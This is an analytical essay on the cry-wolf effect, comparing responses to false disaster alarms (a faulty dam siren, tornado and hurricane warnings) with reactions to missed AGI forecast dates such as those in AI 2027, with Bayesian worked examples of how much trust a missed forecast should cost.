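The first and worst false alarm came in July 2020, when a crew working on the system accidentally set off the siren. A recorded voice said the dam had failed and told residents to evacuate immediately. Cars filled the road out of town, and the siren sounded for more than 40 minutes. A stuck horse trailer blocked Collienne Becker's way, so she turned back and waited in her driveway, expecting to die.

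After the sixth failure, in August 2023, the town declared a state of emergency and urged Seattle to fix the system. Seattle replaced it that October. Residents complained that the new siren was too quiet, and the following March it too gave a false alarm.

Becker says that if the siren sounded again she would probably panic but wait to find out whether it was real, because she no longer trusts it. The mayor, Jim Ribail, says he has driven to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and "nobody's coming up". These accounts are among the clearest descriptions of a cry-wolf effect in any of the cases. The effect may work by making people who once left immediately stop to check first.

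Checking may be a sensible response to this siren. Suppose the dam has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in any year. With two false alarms a year, only about one siren in 20,000 would be real. If a life is worth $1.5 million, as in the earlier examples, leaving is worth about $75 to a person who would certainly die if she stayed during a real failure, and an hour of her time is worth about $11.50. Leaving would still be worthwhile, but a reliable way to check would save most people the trip. Residents have up to an hour to get out, so a five-minute phone call adds little danger unless everyone then reaches the road at the same time.

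PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* advises explaining why a false alarm happened. Explaining that a hurricane turned at the last minute shows people that the danger was real. An explanation may not help much after a siren malfunctions, because people who are told the equipment is faulty have good reason to doubt the next siren, at least until someone repairs it.

The accounts from Carnation can't show how large the effect is. Nobody seems to have counted how many people left each time. An empty evacuation site doesn't mean everyone stayed home, since most of the traffic during the first alarm went in another direction. Even a full count would need a comparison with a similar town whose siren had worked properly, because people may also leave less often once they have learned to look for news online. Selection is also a problem, since a town that kept evacuating calmly after every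 false alarm would be less likely to attract a reporter.

Residents reacted in different ways. The director of the town's senior centre says the false alarms left her organisation better prepared to evacuate. Nautilus describes the same split in Hawaii, where a state agency mistakenly warned of an incoming missile in January 2018 and took 38 minutes to correct the error. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more willing to take precautions next time.

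## Dated AI forecasts that have passed, and how people reacted

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level machine intelligence since the 1950s, and nothing widely accepted as AGI had arrived by any of the dates that have passed. Forecasts of narrower abilities have a better record, and some of those abilities arrived earlier than forecast. Most warnings that AI could kill people on a vast scale gave no date, or one that hasn't arrived. People arguing over whether AI forecasters have cried wolf often treat all three as a single record.

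### Forecasts of AGI

Leaders of the field made some of the earliest failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), a website, also quotes Marvin Minsky predicting in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years, and Hans Moravec predicting in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Minsky later disputed his quotation, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026). I. J. Good was more careful, writing in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

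In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Musk named no test, so it is unclear whether a system that outdoes nearly everyone at mathematics but can't reliably run an office would count. If he meant AGI, he was wrong about 2025 and would still have been wrong on 19 November 2026, when the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

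Victor Taelin, a programmer, made a forecast that was much easier to grade. He said he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the forecast false. His definition was so narrow, though, that he could have won the bet without building anything other people would call AGI.

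Keenable lists 29 people whose dated forecasts about AI or automation failed. Twelve of them made their forecasts between 2016 and 2025, and many of the recent forecasts are about self-driving cars. The list includes only one failure per person and leaves out forecasts that came true, so it can't show how often AI forecasts fail.

Several well-known AGI forecasts are not yet due. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. The AI company Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed counting that forecast as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously lacks abilities such as automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay,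 predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

### AI 2027

The forecast with the most detailed public grading is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025. It describes how AI might automate all coding and then advance to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027.

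The title of AI 2027 made its forecast look more certain than it was. In a note added in November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for AGI, but that their median estimates were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 70% chance that AGI will come after 2027. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

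In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast reality moved on each measure compared with the scenario, and puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
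| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The score on the software test was forecast to rise 13 percentage points from 72%, but it rose 2.5. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. A simple mean of all 15 individual predictions gives 75% instead of 65%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the method behind the 65% figure was meant to keep one subject from dominating.

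By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, AI would be able to replace an AI company's human programmers by mid-2027. But their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, so some of the improvement may come from no longer counting one of their worst misses. They also acknowledge that China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, as it does in the scenario, and that their biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public mind.

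Their view changed sharply in November. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

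The five-month lead is based on an uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The lead also doesn't cancel the earlier misses. But the main events of *AI 2027* are set in 2027, so it is too early to tell whether that part of the forecast has failed.

### Narrower capabilities

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Keenable counts this as a miss because later public estimates at major companies were around 25% to 30%. Those estimates are now out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

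Amodei's deadline was September 2025. If he meant all the code in the world, he was far off. If he meant code at his own company, he seems to have been at least eight months late, judging by the published figure, but right about the direction of the change and roughly right about its scale. That figure comes from Anthropic itself, and companies can count AI-written code in different ways.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it met one of its targets, which was to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in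 over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, though it would contradict a claim that the system could work alone.

Other misses show why the wording of a forecast matters. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous unsolved math problem) in 2025. None did, but he had left a 40% chance of that. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, aimed for a billion AI agents by the end of 2025. He missed by a long way, but his number was a company goal rather than a prediction.

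Groups of forecasters made errors in both directions. In a survey about AI in 2025, they expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that forecasters as a whole overestimated capabilities but should not change their views much. It also finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on the tests, so they may have overestimated by more.

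### Forecasts that were too slow

Lists of failed AI forecasts contain few that were too cautious. Keenable's list has only one from the past decade. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era, the period of progress built on large neural networks. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, and investment in AI grew.

Other forecasts also expected too little progress. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests, one of competition mathematics and one of knowledge across many subjects. Ajeya Cotra, whose model of AI timelines influenced many later forecasts, assumed that better methods would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander,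 a co-author of *AI 2027*, which puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a gain of less than four times, and 200% to more than 240 times.

Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to a 2021 blog post about what AI would be like by 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, which announced the scenario, praises the post's accuracy but lists several errors. Two events came earlier than he had forecast. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He had also expected more AI propaganda than appeared. In August 2026, even his version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the authors inferred from METR's report three months later.

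Sceptics of AI progress have also been criticised for failed forecasts. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of having thought further progress implausible at each new generation of AI since 2019. This is an opponent's summary, written during a dispute, but failed forecasts of this kind seldom prompt complaints about crying wolf.

### The accusation of crying wolf

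At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He argued that people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended.

Jones (2026) makes the charge more angrily in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, on the website of the British campaign Pull The Plug. Jones argues that technology executives exaggerate the dangers of their products to make the products seem powerful, and that journalists repeat the claims without asking for evidence. Jones's examples include Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years and Musk's prediction fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Both are fair examples of overconfidence, but neither is a warning about AI. Jones also says that warnings about lost jobs and loss of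 control have not come true, but does not give the dates by which anyone had said they would.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the warnings about AI in a longer history. He recalls the British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next one would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. These examples are a reason to start out sceptical of predictions of catastrophe, but they can't show that a particular one is wrong. Nor could anyone look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would have survived.

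A different complaint is that the warnings can't be proved false. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. They run a company, Mechanize, whose work some of that community say will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. The same warning can't be both unfalsifiable and already proved false, but the two complaints can apply to different people's warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known voices on extinction risk, has repeatedly declined to give dates, so he is open to this complaint but not to Roose's.

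*The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem* blames AI companies for controlling the evidence behind their own warnings. The public hears that a model did something alarming but has no neutral test of the claim. If that is the problem, a warning could lose credibility before any forecast date has passed.

Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted that AI would improve very quickly have clearly been right, but that those who predicted it would transform the world cannot yet point to the growth, job losses or changes in daily life that this would bring. Critics often merge these two predictions, but separating them explains how both sides can claim that the record supports them.

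### Replies to the accusation

One defender of AI safety advocates checked five public accusations of crying wolf, including Roose's, and found that none cited a specific forecast of catastrophe that had proved false. The defender also asked for examples on Twitter and received none, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably already sympathised with the advocates.

The appeal did turn up proposals for strict rules on AI systems that now look harmless. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a non-profit, set a level of computing power at which it said systems could threaten human existence, and companies had already passed that level. The defender calls this a mistake that adds to the impression of crying wolf, but not a failed prediction, because someone can want precautions against an unlikely disaster. The same reasoning applies to the 2023 open letter that called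 for a six-month pause in AI development, which gave no date for a catastrophe. In another common example, OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 in 2019 because of worries about misinformation and other misuse, rather than extinction.

Recent warnings give probabilities over a stated period. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or wider disaster. A quiet year would be only weak evidence against Shlegeris's estimate, as the quiet week at New Madrid was against Browning's. Other defenders cite the cost-loss rule, under which a bad enough disaster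 justifies many false alarms.

Defenders disagree about how to avoid being accused of crying wolf in future. Some want forecasters to stress their uncertainty and publish fewer dates. Others argue that politicians don't act urgently on heavily qualified statements, and would rather lose some credibility than understate the danger. The defender who searched for failed predictions accepts that it will be fair to say the AI safety movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years.

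### Moving the date later, then earlier

*AI 2027* was written by forecasters who have published enough of their past forecasts to show how often they changed their minds. The table gives the date by which each forecaster thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. The early entries are partly reconstructed from old statements.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
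| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men made their largest revisions before 2025, moving their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo brought his median forward by 43 years between 2018 and 2022. After the scenario came out, he pushed it back by about three years.

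The shift to a later forecast made headlines. The Guardian ran "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that some of the articles implied the authors had been confident about 2027. Several also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a new figure based on medians, which made the delay look longer than it was. A reader had earlier urged the authors to publicise small revisions as they made them, expecting some mockery at first but more credibility in the end. The authors shared the worry, but thought that renaming the scenario would have serious drawbacks as a way to repeat something they had said from the start.

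The delay did not end public interest in AI warnings, though people can be interested in a claim without believing it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which is sceptical of the danger, calls it odd that his posts had such an impact when others had been saying much the same for years. It suggests that they may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives.

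The authors moved their dates forward again in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and complained that forecasters should have made many of these changes months earlier. "Past predictive failures are not what is important," he wrote. Readers who follow AI forecasts closely may well agree, but Roose was worried about other people.

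Wennerberg wrote the day after the November update that few people outside a small community take the forecasters very seriously. His evidence is an anecdote from a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry. The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction seemed so disconnected. He partly blames tone, saying that Hubinger mentions human extinction as if it were a fun fact and Shlegeris buries it in qualifications. That audience may never have believed the forecasters, in which case a missed date could not have reduced its trust in them.

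### Evidence on trust

None of these reactions is direct evidence that a failed AI forecast lowers belief in its author or in later warnings. Roose and Jones describe a loss of belief but don't measure it. The headlines of early 2026 show what editors thought was news. The survey of public concern that the *AI 2027* team used in its grading showed no rise in AI's prominence, but it measured attention rather than trust, and the team doubts that it chose a good measure.

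An experiment could test the claim fairly easily. Researchers could show everyone the same new warning about AI, after telling a random half about the same person's earlier failed forecast. Adding a third group, told about someone else's failed forecast, would show whether one forecaster's mistake damages trust in others. It would also matter whether the earlier forecast gave a probability and whether its author had admitted the error.

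Real forecasts would be a better test, because people in an experiment may not care about a prediction they first heard a few minutes earlier. Sakakibara and Ozono questioned the same people before and after the date of the Japanese disaster prophecy, and researchers could do the same with *AI 2027*. They would need to start before the end of 2027. They would also need to include people who have never heard of the scenario for comparison, because opinions about AI are likely to change for many other reasons in the meantime.

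## Which findings carry over to AGI forecasts

Most people kept responding to tornado and hurricane warnings after false alarms. People may be more likely to stop responding to AGI forecasts after earlier ones prove wrong. Most of the differences between the two settings probably increase that risk and a few probably reduce it, but researchers have not measured how much any of them matters.

### Hits, misses and publicity

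People who live with tornado warnings see some of them come true, which gives them a reason to keep listening. Until AGI arrives, every forecast that it will arrive by a certain date will turn out wrong when that date passes, no matter how skilled the forecaster is. A correct forecast can't restore trust until AGI exists, and by then it may be too late to prepare. People are therefore more likely to stop responding to AGI forecasts than to tornado warnings, although forecasters can partly make up for this by also forecasting narrower abilities, since those forecasts can be checked sooner and some prove right.

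Missed AGI dates are also easier to notice than false weather alarms. An AGI forecast may have the year in its title, and critics collect and publicise the failures. In the tornado surveys, people's impressions of how common false alarms were had almost no relation to the actual FAR, so weather false alarms may do little harm partly because people don't notice them. But this can't be the whole explanation. Families in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha knew the storm had missed them, and about nine in ten left again for Fran eight weeks later.

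Many people will not react to a missed AGI date because they never expected AGI by then. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that respondents on the whole considered transformative AI developments unlikely. The researchers worry that this attitude could lead to underinvestment in long-term safety measures, though they say it is unclear how informed people's guesses are. People who start out doubtful have little belief to lose, so a missed date can do only limited damage, though it might still make them harder to persuade later.

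Forecasters and critics can also disagree about whether an AGI forecast failed. An inspector can check for tornado damage, but definitions of AGI differ. A forecaster's admirers can say that the AI of the day was close enough to AGI, and critics can count a forecast as a failure even if its author gave it only a 20% chance. People may therefore judge the result by what they already thought, so a missed date could change fewer minds than a clear failure would.

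Finally, precautions can't stop a tornado, but governments or companies that heeded an AGI warning could delay AGI, so if the predicted date passes without AGI, the warning might have worked. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates after 1999, and when 2000 began with few problems, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. An AGI forecaster whose warning led to a slowdown could have the same trouble getting credit. Forecasters who were simply wrong can also claim that their warnings delayed AGI, so the claim is credible only if someone can point to the slowdown.

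### Costs and audiences

Sheltering from a tornado takes little effort and evacuating for a hurricane is expensive, but the cost of responding to an AGI forecast depends on the response. A law requiring AI companies to report their safety test results is cheap compared with a catastrophe. Halting AI development for several years would be very expensive, and the companies that would lose money have a strong reason to bring up old failed forecasts. Under the cost-loss rule, a missed date should hardly affect support for the reporting law but could end support for a halt.

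Preparing for AGI also requires people to act differently than they otherwise would. In the token game, Bolton and Katok found that past errors made students less likely to follow a forecast only when it went against their usual choice. Plain recommendations were less effective in these cases, which they attribute to "false certainty", because a recommendation gives no hint that it might be wrong. A forecaster who announces that AGI will arrive in 2027 and that governments must act now is making much the same kind of recommendation.

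Nearly all the weather evidence comes from households and students, but the people whose response to AGI forecasts matters most are legislators, officials and company directors. An ordinary family can do little about AGI, so its behaviour might not change even if it stopped believing the forecasts. Officials can ask experts to check a forecast, which should make them less dependent on the forecaster's record. But they also have to defend money spent on a disaster that never comes.

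*Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers, local policymakers and legal experts. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they feared blame if nothing happened. This fear seems well founded, since in one of the studies even judges and lawyers considered the decision to warn less justifiable when the risk had not materialised. Professional training evidently doesn't stop people from judging a warning by its outcome, so policymakers may not forgive a missed date more easily than the public does.

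The same studies suggest that false alarms could do harm even if no one ignores a warning, by making people reluctant to give one. Participants were more reluctant to warn when they would be the only one doing so, or when the risk was speculative and lacked objective evidence. Danger from AGI is a speculative risk. If researchers see colleagues ridiculed over missed dates, some may keep their own worries private, and policymakers would then hear fewer warnings than experts think they should.

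### Rival sources with something to gain

Americans get their official tornado warnings from a single agency, but AGI forecasts come from companies, researchers and commentators who give different dates. If ten forecasters each name a different year from 2026 to 2035 and AGI arrives in 2033, the public will have seen seven forecasts fail before one proves right.

Whether this hurts the forecaster who named 2033 depends on whether people keep track of who said what. If they do, each missed date should discredit only the person who named it. If they treat "the AI people" as one source, she will have seven failures against her before her own date arrives. In the snow experiment by Su and colleagues, disagreement between two forecasters did little harm to trust. But participants saw both forecasts side by side and knew which forecaster had been wrong, information that newspaper readers rarely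 have.

Unlike the Weather Service, AI companies also have products to sell. They can use a forecast of AGI to attract investors and staff, and critics such as Jones already suspect that executives exaggerate for this reason. If a company's date passes without AGI, people may decide that the company misled them. That would be closer to the fable, in which the boy knew there was no wolf. A missed date would probably damage a company's credibility more than that of a researcher who gave up a job to issue a warning.

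### An unfamiliar event with visible progress

False alarms are more likely to make people respond less to AGI forecasts than to tornado warnings, because nobody has experienced AGI. People in Oklahoma know that tornadoes are real, so a false alarm may lower their opinion of the forecaster but can't persuade them that tornadoes don't exist. But a missed AGI date can make people doubt that AGI will ever arrive. A failed prediction can make even a familiar danger seem less likely. Fewer Missourians expected a damaging earthquake after Browning's date passed, although his failed prediction had not reduced the risk.

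Visible progress in AI should have the opposite effect. Just as people who doubt an official can still watch a hurricane approach on television, people who doubt an AGI forecaster can see what the latest AI systems do. If those systems keep taking over work that people used to do, a new forecast may seem plausible even to someone who remembers the old ones.

The comparison with a hurricane is limited because forecasters can measure how far a storm is from land, but there is no agreed measure of how far AI is from AGI. People may also take comfort from progress, as Roose suggested when he said that companies keep releasing systems and the world keeps not ending. They may see each release as they would a hurricane that passed without damaging their house. Visible progress could therefore make people take forecasts of AGI more seriously but warnings about its dangers less seriously.

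### What a missed date should teach

Some loss of trust after a missed date is justified. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be informed or uninformed. If she is informed, the probability she states is the right one. If she is uninformed, her forecast is worthless, and the reader puts the chance of AGI by the date at 10%. She says 50%, and the date passes without AGI.

An informed forecaster's 50% leaves a 50% chance of a quiet deadline, while the uninformed view leaves a 90% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is informed falls from 50% to

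0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 36%.

If she had said 90%, it would fall to 10%. The table also shows how likely the reader should think AGI is by the original date and, once that date has passed, within another period of the same length. It assumes that the forecaster repeats her probability for the new period and that the uninformed view stays at 10%.

| Forecaster's probability | Chance that she is informed, after the date passes | Reader's estimate for the first period | Reader's estimate for the next period |
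|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 18% |

The reader has good reason to put much less trust in a forecaster whose 90% forecast missed, but not to dismiss AGI itself, because her estimate can't fall below the 10% she would have held without the forecaster. If AGI's arrival would always cause the loss, she should take a precaution with a cost-loss ratio of 1% in every row of the table, both before and after the missed date. She should give up a precaution with a ratio of 20% only after the missed 90% forecast. If AGI would cause the loss only one time in ten, her estimates of disaster would be a tenth as large, and only precautions with ratios of about 2% or less would still be worthwhile after a missed date.

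After three missed forecasts that each gave a 50% probability, the chance that the forecaster is informed falls to about 15%, which is still higher than after a single missed forecast that gave 90%. This assumes that each miss is separate evidence. If ten forecasters relied on the same wrong argument, their ten missed dates should count as little more than one miss.

The calculation also assumes that the reader learns nothing except that AGI did not arrive. Suppose AI has made a lot of progress by the date, and that this much progress was twice as likely if the forecaster was informed than if she wasn't. If she had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then, the chance that she is informed would be 53%, slightly higher than before the date passed, because the progress would more than offset the miss. If she had said 90%, the chance that she is informed would be only 18%.

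If decades passed with no AGI and little progress, the reader should lower the 10% too. But she would be responding to what happened in AI, which she could see without knowing that anyone had made a forecast.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes how false alarms can lead people to dismiss a real danger. After earlier disease scares came to little, people concluded that experts were alarmist and that pandemics were nothing to worry about, and then COVID-19 arrived. The essay recommends estimating the probability of the next danger and asking whether it is high enough to justify precautions. This is the cost-loss rule again, and under it a person can think less of a forecaster and still prepare for what she warned about.

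### Expired climate dates

Forecasts of climate catastrophe resemble AGI forecasts more closely than tornado warnings do, because they concern an unprecedented worldwide event, come from many sources, and sometimes give a date. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, point out that people can observe the outcome of such a forecast only when it fails. If one came true, few people would be able to check the forecaster's record.

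*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a news release, describes a study of 79 forecasts of climate catastrophes going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the dates had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and other people did so in fewer than half of theirs.

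The release also says that "the apocalypse is always about 20 years out", because the average forecast looked 22 years ahead before 2000 and 21 years ahead afterwards. Those averages are misleading. Only 11 of the forecasts date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones must have expired by the end of 2020. More than half of the later forecasts therefore looked less than 21 years ahead, and some much more distant dates must have raised the average.

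Rode and Fischbeck used search results to measure how visible each forecast was, and found that those mentioning uncertainty were less visible. If the same is true of AGI forecasts, the public will mostly hear from the forecasters who would lose the most credibility if they were wrong. Taken literally, a forecast with no uncertainty gives the event a 100% chance, so in the updating example, if the deadline passed without the event, the chance that the forecaster is informed would fall to zero. But fame could explain some of the pattern. Prince Charles, one of the forecasters on the list, would have been more visible than almost any scientist even if he had expressed uncertainty.

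The list has other weaknesses. Rode and Fischbeck (2019) compiled *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* from online sources and internet searches, which are likely to turn up forecasts that critics had already mocked. Some entries were also conditional. Prince Charles, for example, warned of ecosystem collapse if the world did not act. A deadline for action can pass long before the collapse is due, but people may remember the deadline as the date of the disaster. They could make the same mistake about calls to regulate AI before a certain year.

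The study can't show that expired dates reduced trust in climate science, because nothing in the published summaries suggests that Rode and Fischbeck measured trust. They argue that repeated failures can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science, and Fischbeck compares the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf. That is plausible, but researchers have struggled to confirm the same hypothesis for tornadoes. Testing it would require surveying people who had heard the forecasts, both before and after the dates passed.

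Their distinction between events and consequences is more useful for AGI forecasts. Sea levels can rise as forecast without causing an apocalyptic flood, because people adapt. If a forecaster presents the two as a single prediction for dramatic effect and the flood doesn't come, people may blame the sea-level science, even though it was right. Likewise, someone who forecasts that AI will automate programming and then take over the world in the same year risks discrediting the first claim if the second alone fails.

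Rode and Fischbeck recommend making smaller forecasts over shorter periods, so that people can learn how reliable a forecaster is before they have to judge her largest claims. Some AI forecasters already do this. Giving no dates also has a drawback. A 2019 post listed in *Tipping point*, a page of a University of Nottingham blog, says that it might be dangerous to keep extending climate deadlines forever, but that having no deadlines could make the problem difficult to talk about.

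### Credibility after a wrong forecast

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark measured how much credibility forecasters lose. In the first of three experiments, 291 people read about a volcano whose lava might travel 3.5 km. An expert called this "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both phrases, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, then did so again after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

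Credibility fell in every group, most when the expert had used only the word and least when the expert had used only the number. In the second experiment, with 243 people and a forest fire or a flood, credibility fell about as much after a range of "10–30%" as after "20%". In the third, with 246 people, the width of the range made no significant difference. Everyone in that experiment saw numbers, yet credibility ratings from less numerate participants still fell by 0.62 points after the flood and 1.07 after the fire.

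People trusted the expert less but took more precautions, which makes sense because the expert had underestimated the danger. When participants in the volcano experiment saw the same forecast again, supposedly two years later, they were more willing to evacuate the nearby city. On a scale from 1 ("definitely should evacuate") to 5 ("definitely should not"), the average moved from 2.67 to 2.06. That is about half a standard deviation, though Jenkins and colleagues describe it as little change. In the other two experiments, people became willing to pay more for insurance.

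A missed AGI date is the opposite error, because the forecaster said something was likely and it did not happen. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), the same researchers also tested this case and found that numbers protected credibility only when the stated probability was low. These experiments therefore don't support their advice to use numbers when the forecast is that AGI will probably arrive by 2030.

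A forecaster's choice of words can still affect how much credibility she loses when an event doesn't happen. In a study of 436 people, presented as a conference poster, Jenkins and Harris (2018) compared phrases that people had interpreted as similar probabilities. When a probable flood failed to reach the forecast distance, an expert who had said there was a "good chance" of it lost more credibility than one who had said it was "not entirely definite". The first phrase draws attention to the event happening, and the second to the possibility that it won't. But people had taken the first to mean 80% and the second to mean 70%, so part of the difference in lost credibility may be justified. People might also be less likely to act on an AGI forecast that used phrases like the second one.

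Two later experiments, with 258 and 601 North American adults, included both correct and wrong forecasts. An imaginary financial adviser gave a stock a low or a high chance of rising, in words or in numbers. In the second experiment, the adviser's average credibility was 5.50 after a correct forecast and 2.61 after a wrong one, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. When the adviser had given a high chance, using a word or a number again made no difference. People's ratings depended mostly on whether following the forecast had turned out well, and hardly at all on how close the stated probability had come to the outcome. If readers judge AGI forecasters like this, someone who says 75% and turns out wrong will get little credit for having allowed a 25% chance of that.

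Another study by Caviola and colleagues found that when a risk did not materialise, people thought a warner was more trustworthy and less to blame if she had said how likely it was. So a researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years would probably benefit from stating that figure. Nobody appears to have shown the same benefit for forecasts that AGI will more likely than not arrive by a certain date.

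### The case that the weather findings reassure

People kept responding to weather warnings despite false alarms. Most tornado warnings are false, yet Lim and colleagues found no drop in response in the southeastern states. Hurricane evacuees had noticed the false alarm and paid for an unnecessary evacuation, but most of them evacuated again. In the British online experiment, false alarms reduced what people offered to pay for protection, but only slightly.

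These findings suggest that people respond mainly to the present danger. If AI systems are doing most office work in 2030, few people will ignore a new warning because somebody once forecast AGI for 2027. If so, AGI forecasters should worry more about whether their current evidence is convincing than about the dates they forecast in the past.

The people in these studies could judge the present danger in ways that an AGI audience can't. Coastal residents knew what hurricanes do, could follow the storm on television and had officials telling them when to leave. The British participants saw an exact probability from a single source. Someone who reads that AGI is three years away has no experience or official forecast to check the claim against. She has to rely more on the forecaster's word, so the forecaster's record should matter more to her than it did to the evacuees.

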